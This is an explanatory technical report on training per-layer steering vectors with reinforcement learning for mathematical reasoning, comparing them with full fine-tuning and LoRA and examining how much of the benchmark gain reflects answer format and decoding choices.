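# Steering vectors and bias terms trained by reinforcement learning for reasoning

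## Steering vectors, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and the claim under test

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to the internal state of a language model to change the text it produces. Early work used such vectors to shift a model's sentiment, persona or truthfulness. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) at the Russian company T-Tech trained them for mathematics instead. They froze all of the roughly 7.6 billion weights in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and trained one vector for each of its 28 layers, about 100,000 numbers altogether. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.2 to 36.4 percent, while training all the weights gave 37.1 percent.

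Both cases used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which developers use to turn general language models into "reasoning models" that write out long solutions before they answer. It is puzzling that the vectors achieve nearly the same result, since they hold only one number for every 76,000 weights and stay the same whether the problem is about triangles or prime numbers. The model may already have been able to do most of the mathematics, with training only making it more reliable, or part of the measured gain may have little to do with mathematics.

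### How a transformer produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models discussed here are all transformers, which keep one vector for each token position (3,584 numbers long in Qwen2.5-7B) and send it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

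A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: it gives each earlier token a weight and brings in a weighted mixture of what those tokens carry. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. In slightly simplified notation from Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a layer that receives X computes

Y = X + Attention(LN(X))

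Z = Y + MLP(LN(Y)), where MLP(U) = f(UW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

and passes Z to the next layer. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. The W's are weight matrices and f is a nonlinear function. The b's are bias terms, constants that enter the sum whatever the input happens to be.

The unembedding comes after the last layer and is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The model multiplies the final vector by this matrix to give every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It can pick the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling.

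### Steering vectors, computed and trained

Steering replaces a hidden vector h with h + s. When there is one vector per layer, the rule for layer ℓ and token position t is

h(ℓ, t) → h(ℓ, t) + s(ℓ)

The added term is the same for every t and every prompt. Its effect on the output can still vary, because later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum, and because the same shift in logits changes the output more when two tokens are nearly tied than when one is far ahead.

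Researchers also call these vectors bias terms because, in the layer equation, adding s to Z gives the same result as adding s to b₂. The Qwen and Llama models in these experiments have no b₂, so training the vectors amounts to adding the missing bias. In this report, bias-only adaptation means training only these vectors, one per layer.

The most common way to get a steering vector involves no training. A researcher runs the model on one set of texts that show a behaviour and a second set for comparison, then subtracts the average activation on the second set from the average on the first. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) did this for habits such as backtracking, where a model abandons one approach and tries another. Adding the resulting vector made the model backtrack more, and subtracting it had the opposite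 effect.

The drawback of this method is that it measures a model's activations while the model reads, but the vector is meant to change what the model writes. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using a wealth-seeking vector that other researchers had computed by averaging activation differences between pairs of prompts. Each pair posed the same multiple-choice question but ended in opposite answers. Cao and colleagues asked a Llama-2 chat model whether to keep some buried gold secret, inserted "(A)", meaning yes, as its answer, and applied the vector, but the model went on to recommend honesty.

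To fix this, they trained the vector by gradient descent, which adjusts numbers in small steps to improve a chosen score. The score was how much the vector raised the probability of a complete response showing the target behaviour, relative to a response showing the opposite. They also flipped the vector's sign at random during training and reversed the goal to match, so that adding the vector would promote the behaviour and subtracting it would suppress it.

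Trained steering vectors came before computed ones. *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024) credits Subramani and colleagues with the first trained vectors, in 2022. Those vectors made a frozen model reproduce a chosen sentence almost perfectly, but each new sentence needed its own round of gradient descent. Computed vectors became popular a year later.

The closest forerunner of the mathematics experiments used no target behaviour. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, describe vectors of fixed length, added at an early layer and trained only to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. One such vector, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, made the small model Qwen-1.8B write out its working, and accuracy on other problems of the same type rose from 11 to 63 percent. The training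 objective did not refer to correct answers or arithmetic. Random vectors of the same length mostly just reworded the usual reply, if they changed it at all, so the vector's direction mattered as well as its length. However, this was one vector picked from a search on one narrow task, and Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that steering effects vary across inputs and are unreliable for many behaviours.

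### BitFit, the earlier bias-only method

Training only bias terms has a separate history in supervised learning. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) froze the weight matrices of BERT, an older model that classifies text but does not generate it, and trained the existing bias terms along with a new classification layer for each task. The biases made up less than 0.1 percent of the parameters. The larger BERT model averaged 84.2 with BitFit on the validation set of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and 84.1 in the paper's own run with all parameters trained.

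On the smaller BERT, full training averaged 82.3, BitFit 82.4 and the frozen model 62.1. In a control experiment, training an equally small random set of parameters gave 78.5, about four-fifths of the gain from full training. So the biases were a good choice, but almost any subset that small would have given much of the improvement. On a question-answering task, BitFit beat full training when there were few examples but did worse when there were many.

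Ben-Zaken and colleagues had already asked whether fine-tuning teaches a pretrained model new capabilities or exposes ones it learned in pretraining, and they interpreted their BitFit results as support for exposure. BitFit changes more of the model than the later steering vectors do, because it also trains the biases inside attention, and its tasks required a label rather than extended reasoning.

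### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open models, and is usually abbreviated RLVR. The procedure for one problem is as follows.

1. The model samples N complete answers, called rollouts.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known correct one and returns a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program subtracts the average reward of the group from each reward. The difference is that rollout's advantage.
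4. An update to the trainable numbers raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.

The reward does not depend on the quality of the reasoning. In Sinii and colleagues' experiments, a rollout received a reward of 1 only if the correct answer appeared inside a prescribed box template, and 0 otherwise.

As a formula, with x for the problem and yᵢ for the i-th rollout, the update follows

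∇J = E[ a(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

a(x, yᵢ) = rᵢ − b, b = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

J is the expected reward, π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces answer y to problem x, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the trainable numbers, and E is an average over problems and sampled answers. The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, as *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) writes out, so the same advantage multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability. A wrong step in a solution that ends correctly is therefore reinforced with the same weight as the correct steps.

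The quantity b is the baseline. The update computed from a handful of samples is noisy, and *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) explains that subtracting a suitable baseline reduces the noise without biasing the direction. The paper recommends REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), in which the baseline for each rollout is the average reward of the *other* rollouts. The steering papers cite RLOO but write the baseline as the average of the whole group, including the rollout itself. This difference is harmless because, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows, the two versions differ only by the constant factor N/(N − 1), which a slightly different learning rate would offset.

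*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a better-known related method. It subtracts the group's average reward too, but then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct rollouts. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.

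Take one problem with four rollouts, two of them correct. The average reward is 0.5, and so is the standard deviation.

| Rollout | Reward | Group average subtracted | Leave-one-out | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct one | 1 | +0.5 | +0.67 | +1 |
| Each wrong one | 0 | −0.5 | −0.67 | −1 |

All three methods update the model in the same direction here, but by different amounts. Suppose instead that only one of the four rollouts is correct. Subtracting the average gives +0.75 to the correct rollout and −0.25 to each wrong one. GRPO then divides these by 0.43, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58. This multiplies the advantages by 2.3, compared with 2 on the evenly split problem, so GRPO gives relatively more weight to problems that the model nearly always or almost never solves.

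If all four rollouts are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. With 0/1 rewards, the model therefore has to sample a correct solution to a problem before training can reinforce it. Training on easier problems may change what the model samples on harder ones, so its initial samples don't necessarily determine which problems it can eventually solve.

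The formula does not specify which parameters to train. Full fine-tuning uses the gradient to update every weight in the model, and it is the standard of comparison for methods that train fewer parameters. The recovered gain of such a method is its improvement over the base model divided by the improvement from full fine-tuning.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it. This product multiplies the layer's input, so the resulting shift in the layer's output differs from token to token.

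Steering-vector training updates only the vectors s(ℓ). The same s(ℓ) is added at every position, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients at all positions. If a change to s(ℓ) would help at one token and hurt equally at another, the two contributions cancel. The summed gradient therefore favors changes that help on balance across whole solutions and many different problems.

### The elicitation claim and its rival

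In early 2025 researchers disagreed about what RLVR does to a model. The best-known statement of the optimistic account was *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek-AI started from its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base and rewarded only correct answers and a required format, without first showing the model any human-written solutions. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. During training the answers grew longer, and the model more often checked its work, reflected and tried alternatives. DeepSeek-AI describes these habits as emergent, and says it skipped human examples because they might keep the model from exploring better ways to reason. On this view RLVR resembles the reinforcement learning that produced Go and Atari programs, which found strategies nobody had given them.

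The elicitation claim is that RLVR mostly makes existing abilities appear more reliably and seldom creates new ones. DeepSeek's own researchers had made a version of this claim a year earlier. *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning made a model's most frequent answer more likely to be right, but did not raise the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. It suggested that the gain did not reflect better "fundamental capabilities".

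Yue, Chen and colleagues stated the claim most fully in April 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They argue that a base model can already produce the reasoning paths of its RLVR-trained version, and that training makes the rewarded paths more likely. They test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If training adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model misses even after many attempts.

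The phrase "already lie within" needs a limit, because a model that assigns some probability to every token will eventually produce any proof if sampled enough times. Yue and colleagues concede this and restrict the claim to a practical number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. They also restrict it to the RLVR methods of the time. They think distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, can add new reasoning patterns.

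Sinii and colleagues adopt the "working assumption" that a steering vector can amplify features the network already contains but cannot create new ones. Under this assumption, a vector that matches full fine-tuning is evidence for elicitation. Their accuracy figures do not test the assumption.

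## The 2025 experiment: one trained vector per layer against full fine-tuning

Sinii and colleagues first presented the experiment at a workshop of ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. That version tested four models on GSM8K and MATH, two standard sets of mathematics problems with known answers. The full paper appeared in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. It tested seven models on six benchmarks and used a larger training set. Both versions insert and train the vectors in the same way.

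### Where the vector enters

A few lines of code give each transformer layer a trainable vector and add it to the layer's output at every position. The vectors start at zero, so the first rollouts come from the unchanged base model.

At this point the vector simply joins the bias b₂ in the layer equation:

Z + s = Y + f(LN(Y)W₁ + b₁)W₂ + (b₂ + s)

The MLPs in Qwen and Llama are slightly more complicated because they multiply two projections of the input together before applying the output matrix. But the output matrix still comes last, so a constant added after it still acts as a bias. The LessWrong post *calibrating activation vectors using norm* uses this to store a steering vector in an ordinary model file, by writing the vector into the bias of the output projection. The saved model then runs without any special code.

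The position inside the layer matters more for other kinds of steering. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares three positions: before the MLP, directly after it, and after the whole layer, once the MLP's output has been added to the residual stream. The paper's adapters compute a shift from the hidden vector they modify, so an adapter placed directly after the MLP doesn't receive what attention and earlier layers contributed to the residual stream. In the Llama model the paper measured, the MLP's output had 40 to 70 percent of the magnitude of the layer's output. For a constant vector s, the two positions after the MLP are equivalent, since (Y + MLP) + s equals Y + (MLP + s), where Y is the residual stream before the MLP's output is added. A vector added before the MLP would behave differently because it would also pass through the MLP's nonlinear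 function.

The same paper shows what a constant vector leaves out. If training changes the MLP's weights slightly, the MLP's output shifts by a sum of terms, each containing the MLP's input or something computed from it. This shift therefore varies from token to token, whereas a steering vector adds the same shift at every token. But Llama's layers have no bias terms, so full fine-tuning has no parameter that directly produces a constant shift. The vectors are extra parameters rather than a subset of the model's weights, so it is mathematically possible for a steered model to score slightly higher than a fully fine-tuned one.

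### Why one vector has to serve every token

In symbols, the summed gradient of a steering vector is

∂J/∂s(ℓ) = Σₜ ∂J/∂h(ℓ, t)

The sum includes the tokens of the problem statement because the code adds the vector there too. In their 2026 follow-up, Sinii and colleagues used 128 problems with 16 rollouts each for every update. If rollouts averaged 1,000 tokens, one update would combine about two million of these position gradients into a single direction per layer.

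A weight matrix retains more of this information. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows how to compute the gradient for one matrix. At each position, the program multiplies the gradient at the matrix's output by the matrix's input, and adds up the products. The sum records which changes go with which inputs.

A small example with two tokens and two dimensions shows the difference. Suppose the expected reward would rise if the output moved by (1, 0) at the first token and by (−1, 0) at the second. The gradient of a steering vector is the sum of these, which is zero, so the vector does not move. Now suppose the matrix's input is (1, 0) at the first token and (0, 1) at the second. The matrix's gradient is then

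| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 0 |

Adding this to the matrix shifts the first token's output by (1, 0) and the second's by (−1, 0), which is the change each one needed. Full fine-tuning and LoRA can make such updates, but steering vectors cannot. The experiment measures how much accuracy steering vectors lose as a result.

### How many numbers the method trains

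The number of trained parameters is the number of layers times the width of the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so it has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 trained parameters, or about 0.0016 percent of the model according to Sinii and colleagues. The same calculation gives the following counts for other models in the study.

| Model | Layers × width | Trained numbers | Share of all weights |
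|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 × 1,536 | 43,008 | 0.0028% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 × 3,584 | 100,352 | 0.0013% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 × 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.0016% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 × 5,120 | 245,760 | 0.0017% |

LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, but still far more than one vector per layer. The workshop version included a comparison with rank-4 LoRA, applied to the MLP's output matrix in every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, that matrix has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so LoRA trains 4 × (14,336 + 4,096) = 73,728 parameters per layer. The total across the model is about 2.36 million, 18 times as many as the vectors.

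### Training and test data

The four models in the workshop version were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-Math is a variant trained further on mathematical text, and "Instruct" marks a model already trained to follow instructions. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains harder problems from school competitions.

The number of rollouts per problem varied by model but not by method: 16 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 64 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 128 for Llama-3.1-8B. More rollouts help when a model rarely succeeds, since a problem contributes nothing to training if every rollout fails. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 15 percent with 16 rollouts and 72 percent with 128.

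The vectors were trained with a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, 5 to 1,000 times higher than the rate for full fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate was 5 × 10⁻⁴ for the vectors and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the whole model. The vectors need a higher rate because full fine-tuning makes small changes to billions of weights, which add up, while each number in a steering vector has to change more to have a comparable effect. Thinking Machines likewise found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. Still, the comparison depends on how well the researchers tuned each method. If the full run used a rate well below its best, the vectors would look better than they should.

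For the conference version, the group replaced GSM8K and MATH with DeepScaleR, a collection of roughly 40,000 competition-style problems, and trained with the RLOO objective. *Think small*, the paper's poster by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, lists six test sets: the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME; the 2023 edition of AMC, an easier American school competition; MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH; Minerva-Math, a set of undergraduate-level quantitative questions; and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. The test problems thus came from different collections than the training problems, whereas the workshop version used GSM8K and MATH for both training and testing.

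### Scores and recovered gain

The poster gives average accuracy over the six benchmarks for all seven models. The last column is the recovered gain computed from those averages.

| Model | Base | Steering vectors | Full fine-tuning | Recovered gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 | 107% |
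| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 100% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors added 36.4 − 24.2 = 12.2 points and full fine-tuning added 37.1 − 24.2 = 12.9, so the vectors recovered 12.2 / 12.9, or 95 percent, of the gain from full fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-14B, they recovered 16.2 / 15.2, or 107 percent. They recovered at least 95 percent for every one of the seven models except Llama-3.1-8B, where they recovered 5.2 / 7.6, or 68 percent.

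The base scores come from greedy decoding, while the trained models sampled their answers, and this difference affects the size of the gains. Qwen2.5-1.5B's base score of 0.3 is also too low to reflect mathematical ability alone, since the same model reached 23 percent after training only 43,008 parameters.

Values above 100 percent do not show that the vectors are better than full fine-tuning. Their biggest advantage, on Qwen2.5-14B, is one point. Each AIME has 30 problems but counts for a sixth of the average, as much as the 500 problems of MATH500. One AIME problem therefore moves the average by 0.56 points, most of the 0.7-point gap between the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B.

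In the follow-up study's own runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors and full fine-tuning had close average scores but differed more on the two AIME sets. Full fine-tuning led by 30.0 to 18.9 on one set, and the vectors led by 17.8 to 13.3 on the other. On MATH500 the vectors scored 79.8 and full fine-tuning 79.6, and on OlympiadBench the scores were 42.8 and 41.7. The AIME sets have so few problems that the differences on them may be due to chance, so it would be hard to argue from them that the two methods improve the same skills, or that they improve different ones.

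In those runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.9 with vectors and 43.8 with full fine-tuning, so the vectors recovered about 95 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning, compared with 99 percent in the poster's figures. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 25.8 and 26.4, from a base of 21.5, which lowers its recovered gain from 100 percent to about 88. This drop looks large only because full fine-tuning adds less than five points to the Llama model, so a half-point difference in score changes the recovered gain by more than ten percentage points. Sinii and colleagues averaged each score over three evaluation runs, which captures the randomness of sampling answers but not of training, so a second training run with the same settings could produce a different gap.

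In the abstract of their 2025 paper, Sinii and colleagues wrote that the vectors match the accuracy of fully trained models. The abstract of their 2026 follow-up makes a weaker claim, that the vectors explain "a large portion" of the improvement. The scores in both papers support the weaker claim for every model and the stronger one for most of the Qwen models.

### The shortfall, and what LoRA adds

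The workshop abstract reports that steering vectors recovered the accuracy of full fine-tuning and in several cases exceeded it. The match was not complete, though, and the group suspected that the remaining gap came partly from the vectors' inability to tell one token from another. This was the reason for the LoRA comparison, which changes the update in the following way:

steering: h′ = h + s

LoRA: h′ = h + B·A·m

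Here m is the MLP's intermediate result at the current token, just before the output matrix. With rank 4, A reduces m to four numbers. B has four columns, each as long as the residual stream, and the product BAm is the sum of these columns weighted by the four numbers. One can therefore think of rank-4 LoRA as four steering vectors per layer whose strengths the model recomputes at every token. The model could strengthen a direction when a calculation begins and weaken or reverse it when it is time to answer.

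Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B, the model that was the exception for steering vectors, on GSM8K and on MATH. They used LoRA of various ranks and tried a range of learning rates for each. Even rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of such runs. Because they applied LoRA to all the weight matrices, rank 1 still had about 3 million trained parameters, 23 times as many as the steering vectors have.

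Together with the 68 percent for steering vectors, the LoRA result suggests that Llama-3.1-8B can get the full benefit of this training without billions of trainable weights, but needs something that a constant vector lacks. The obvious candidate is a strength that varies by token. The evidence is indirect, because Thinking Machines used different training data and a different test, and because LoRA also had more trainable parameters than the vectors. A cleaner test would train steering vectors and a token-dependent method on DeepScaleR with the same number of parameters.

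The choice of models also matters. Thinking Machines picked Llama for these runs because Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on data that improves its math, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning contributes. Five of the seven models in the steering experiment belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and a sixth had already been instruction-tuned. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model with neither advantage, is also the only one on which the vectors clearly fell behind full fine-tuning.

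This partly fits the elicitation claim, since constant vectors that can only bring out what a model already does well should work best on models with a strong mathematical background. But full fine-tuning also did little for Llama-3.1-8B, which reached 11.5 percent, less than half of Qwen2.5-7B's score before any reinforcement learning. The 2.4-point gap between the vectors and full fine-tuning could reflect abilities that only full fine-tuning created, or existing abilities that the model needs at some tokens and not at others, and the accuracy scores fit both explanations.

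### What the method saves in training

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) times four phases of each training step: generating the rollouts, scoring them, updating the weights, and sending the new weights to the software that will generate the next rollouts. Steering vectors nearly eliminate the time needed for the last phase and greatly reduce the memory needed for the update, but they reduce the total running time much less.

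The poster gives measurements for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| | Full fine-tuning | Steering vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sending new weights, each time | 5.32 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| Sending new weights, whole run | 28 minutes | 22 seconds |
| Optimizer state | 7.5 GB | 128 KB |

The first two rows imply that the run had about 315 updates. If each update used 128 problems, as in the follow-up, the model was trained on about 40,000 problems, or roughly one pass through DeepScaleR.

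The follow-up used Adam, a standard training algorithm whose optimizer state consists of two running averages per trained number, one of the gradient and one of its square. The optimizer state sizes on the poster correspond to one byte per trained number, but Adam in its usual 32-bit form needs eight. Unless the group used a compressed variant, the actual sizes were probably closer to 64 GB and 1 MB. The ratio between the methods is about 61,000 to 1 either way.

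In practice, this matters most for memory. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as generating text with the same model, because it stores gradients and optimizer state for all the weights. LoRA training needs only slightly more hardware than generation. Training steering vectors requires storing even less, so it should need no more hardware than LoRA. The vectors are also easy to copy or exchange. At two bytes per number, those for Llama-3.1-8B take 256 KB, compared with about 16 GB for a new copy of the model.

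Computing the update still takes a lot of computation. For each token, an N-by-N weight matrix requires N² multiplications in the forward pass. The backward pass requires another N² to carry the gradient through the matrix to the layers below, and N² more to compute the gradient for the matrix itself. Freezing the matrix lets the trainer skip only this last part. Thinking Machines uses this calculation to show that LoRA requires slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning.

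For steering vectors the figure is almost exactly two-thirds, because summing the gradients at a layer's output takes only N additions per token. The backward pass must still run all the way to the first layer, because that layer also has a vector, and its gradient depends on everything above it.

Generating the rollouts takes about as long as before, because a model with steering vectors still has to pass each token through all of its frozen weights, one token after another, and adding the vectors takes almost no time. Generation is usually the longest phase of a training step. In a 2026 NVIDIA study, *Accelerating RL Post-Training with Speculative Decoding in NeMo RL*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues found that it took 65 to 72 percent of each step for two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models in the steering experiment, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports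 at least 50 percent once the batches are reasonably large. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49 percent on a workload with shorter answers and cite studies that found over 90 percent when answers were very long.

These shares limit the possible speed-up. If generation takes 65 percent of a step and the forward and backward computation takes the rest, cutting that computation by a third shortens the step by less than 12 percent. If generation takes 90 percent, the same cut shortens the step by about 3 percent.

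Faster weight transfer adds a little to this. In the workshop version, training took between about 2.5 hours for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and about 120 hours for the slowest Llama run, on 16 H100 accelerators. The other runs typically took nine hours, and the 28 minutes of sending weights would be about 5 percent of that. In their poster, Sinii and colleagues describe "a huge difference in cost", which is fair for memory and communication but not for total computation.

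### What Sinii and colleagues concluded

Sinii and colleagues draw different conclusions from similar results in the two versions. In the workshop abstract, they present the experiment as a test of the elicitation claim and conclude that the result supports the view that the required skills "pre-exist in the base model". This conclusion relies on their working assumption that steering vectors only amplify existing features.

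The conference abstract omits that conclusion and instead claims that the results "tighten the upper bound on the parameter budget" for this kind of reasoning, and that millions of adapter weights are unnecessary. The result is an upper bound because a successful run with 131,072 numbers shows that this many are enough for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but does not show that fewer would fail. The bound applies only to the trained parameters, which still depend on the roughly 8 billion frozen weights to process the problem and produce the solution.

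This second claim does not depend on any assumption about amplification. The scores support it directly for the Qwen models and the instruction-tuned Llama, but on Llama-3.1-8B, training one vector per layer did not match full fine-tuning.

The main limitation the group states, and the one behind the LoRA comparison, is that the same vector applies at every token, which may limit performance. In the follow-up, Sinii and colleagues add that the vectors train together and adapt to one another, so the total improvement does not show how much any single layer contributes. They therefore trained each layer's vector on its own. The original experiment also covers only mathematics and models with up to 14 billion parameters, so it leaves open whether constant vectors would do as well on programming tasks or in much larger models.

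## How much of the gain is answer format, decoding and memorised test questions

A model's benchmark score can rise without better reasoning if the model puts its answer where the grading program checks for it, makes fewer random errors, or recalls a test problem from its pretraining data. Any of these could raise scores for both steering vectors and full fine-tuning, so their similar scores don't yet show what either method changed.

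### Answers the grader cannot find

In the workshop version of the steering experiment, Sinii and colleagues scored test answers by the same rule as the reward, counting an answer only if it was correct and inside the box template. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.63 percent on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.08 percent. Steering vectors raised these scores to 73.8 and 70.4 percent, and full fine-tuning raised them to 78.9 and 76.5 percent.

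A baseline score of 0.63 percent is roughly the product of how often the model solves the problem and how often it boxes its answer, so it cannot measure reasoning ability. A model would score 0.6 percent if it solved 60 percent of the problems but boxed only one answer in a hundred, or if it boxed every answer but solved only 0.6 percent of the problems.

The near-zero baseline also inflates the share of the gain that the vectors recover. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, that share is (73.8 − 0.6) / (78.9 − 0.6), or 93 percent. If the untrained model could really solve 60 percent of the problems, the share would be 13.8 / 18.9, or 73 percent, although the gap between the two trained models would still be five points.

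The transfer from GSM8K to MATH is consistent with a large format effect. Vectors trained on GSM8K's grade-school problems raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on the harder MATH set from 1.5 to 48.7 percent, compared with 51.4 percent for vectors trained on MATH itself. Learning to box the answer would help on both sets, but so would learning to work step by step, and the scores cannot separate the two effects.

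Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives stronger evidence of a real improvement, because it already scored 66.0 percent on GSM8K before training and reached 87.2 percent with either method. For format alone to explain that rise, the untrained model would have had to leave about a quarter of its correct answers outside the box. That is possible, but checking it would require grading the outputs again with a method that also accepts answers outside the box.

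### Grading format and correctness separately

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and scored its answers in three ways. The strict score counts correct answers in the rewarded format, the lenient score counts correct answers in any format, and the third score is how often the model uses the rewarded format, whether or not the answer is correct.

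| | Strict | Lenient | Uses the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Untrained model, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Judging by the confidence intervals, the test had about 120 problems. Training therefore put about 53 more answers into the required format but produced only about four more correct answers, a gain that could easily be chance. In one example, the untrained model worked out the right answer, 7, and failed only because it left off the answer tags. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included the tags.

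The last row of the table comes from a steering experiment in which Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions respond to a recognisable kind of text. They trained one dictionary of 12,288 directions on activations from the untrained model and all the training checkpoints, so the directions are the same at every step and their average strengths can be compared across steps.

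Only about ten directions changed substantially. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the markers around formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. Those that weakened responded to connecting text or to the people, objects and units in the problem. The changes were largest near the output, and about 86 percent of the strengthening happened in the first 50 of 600 training steps.

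Du and colleagues then added the strengthened directions to the last layer of the untrained model:

x′ = x + α · (d₁ + d₂ + … )

Here x is the residual stream, the d's are the dictionary directions and α sets the strength. The added term is the same at every token, so this is ordinary steering at one layer, with a vector taken from the dictionary instead of trained for reward. At α = 10 the steered model matched the trained model on all three measures, within the wide margins of error. At α = 20 the strict score fell to zero. Random directions did not produce the same peak. Du and colleagues report in the abstract that steering recovered around 80 percent of the gain, but the strict scores in the table give 114 percent. The sample is too small to estimate the share precisely, but the experiment shows that a constant vector can produce most of a format gain.

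The same study also contains evidence that format does not explain the whole gain. After another 2,000 training steps at a constant learning rate, the model used the format 98 percent of the time. The lenient score rose from 30.0 percent in the untrained model to 40.8, and the strict score rose from 5.0 to 40.8. The untrained model's strict score would have been near 30 if it had always used the format, so about 25 points of the strict gain come from format and about 11 from additional correct answers.

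A constant vector did much worse with the arithmetic itself. Du and colleagues identified a set of directions that the trained model needs for calculation. Removing them cut its lenient GSM8K score from 35.8 to 24.2 percent. Adding them uniformly to the untrained model did not reproduce the gain. Holding their activation at a chosen level recovered about 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. These directions stay active as the trained model writes but fade in the untrained model. The test used a single layer, so it does not rule out that vectors trained for reward in every layer could keep them active.

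Worked examples in the prompt give another estimate of what an untrained model can do. In a separate comparison by Du and colleagues, such examples raised an untrained model's score on GSM8K from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, close to the trained version's 76.0 percent. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the examples raised the score only from 36.0 to 45.2 percent, about 16 points below the 61.4 percent reached with training. The examples demonstrate a style of reasoning as well as a format, so even the GSM8K gain isn't purely due to format.

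### Random slips and badly chosen prompts

The 2026 follow-up by Sinii and colleagues includes Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average scores over the six benchmarks for both ways of choosing tokens.

| | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.3 | 24.8 |
| Steering vectors | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 46.0 |

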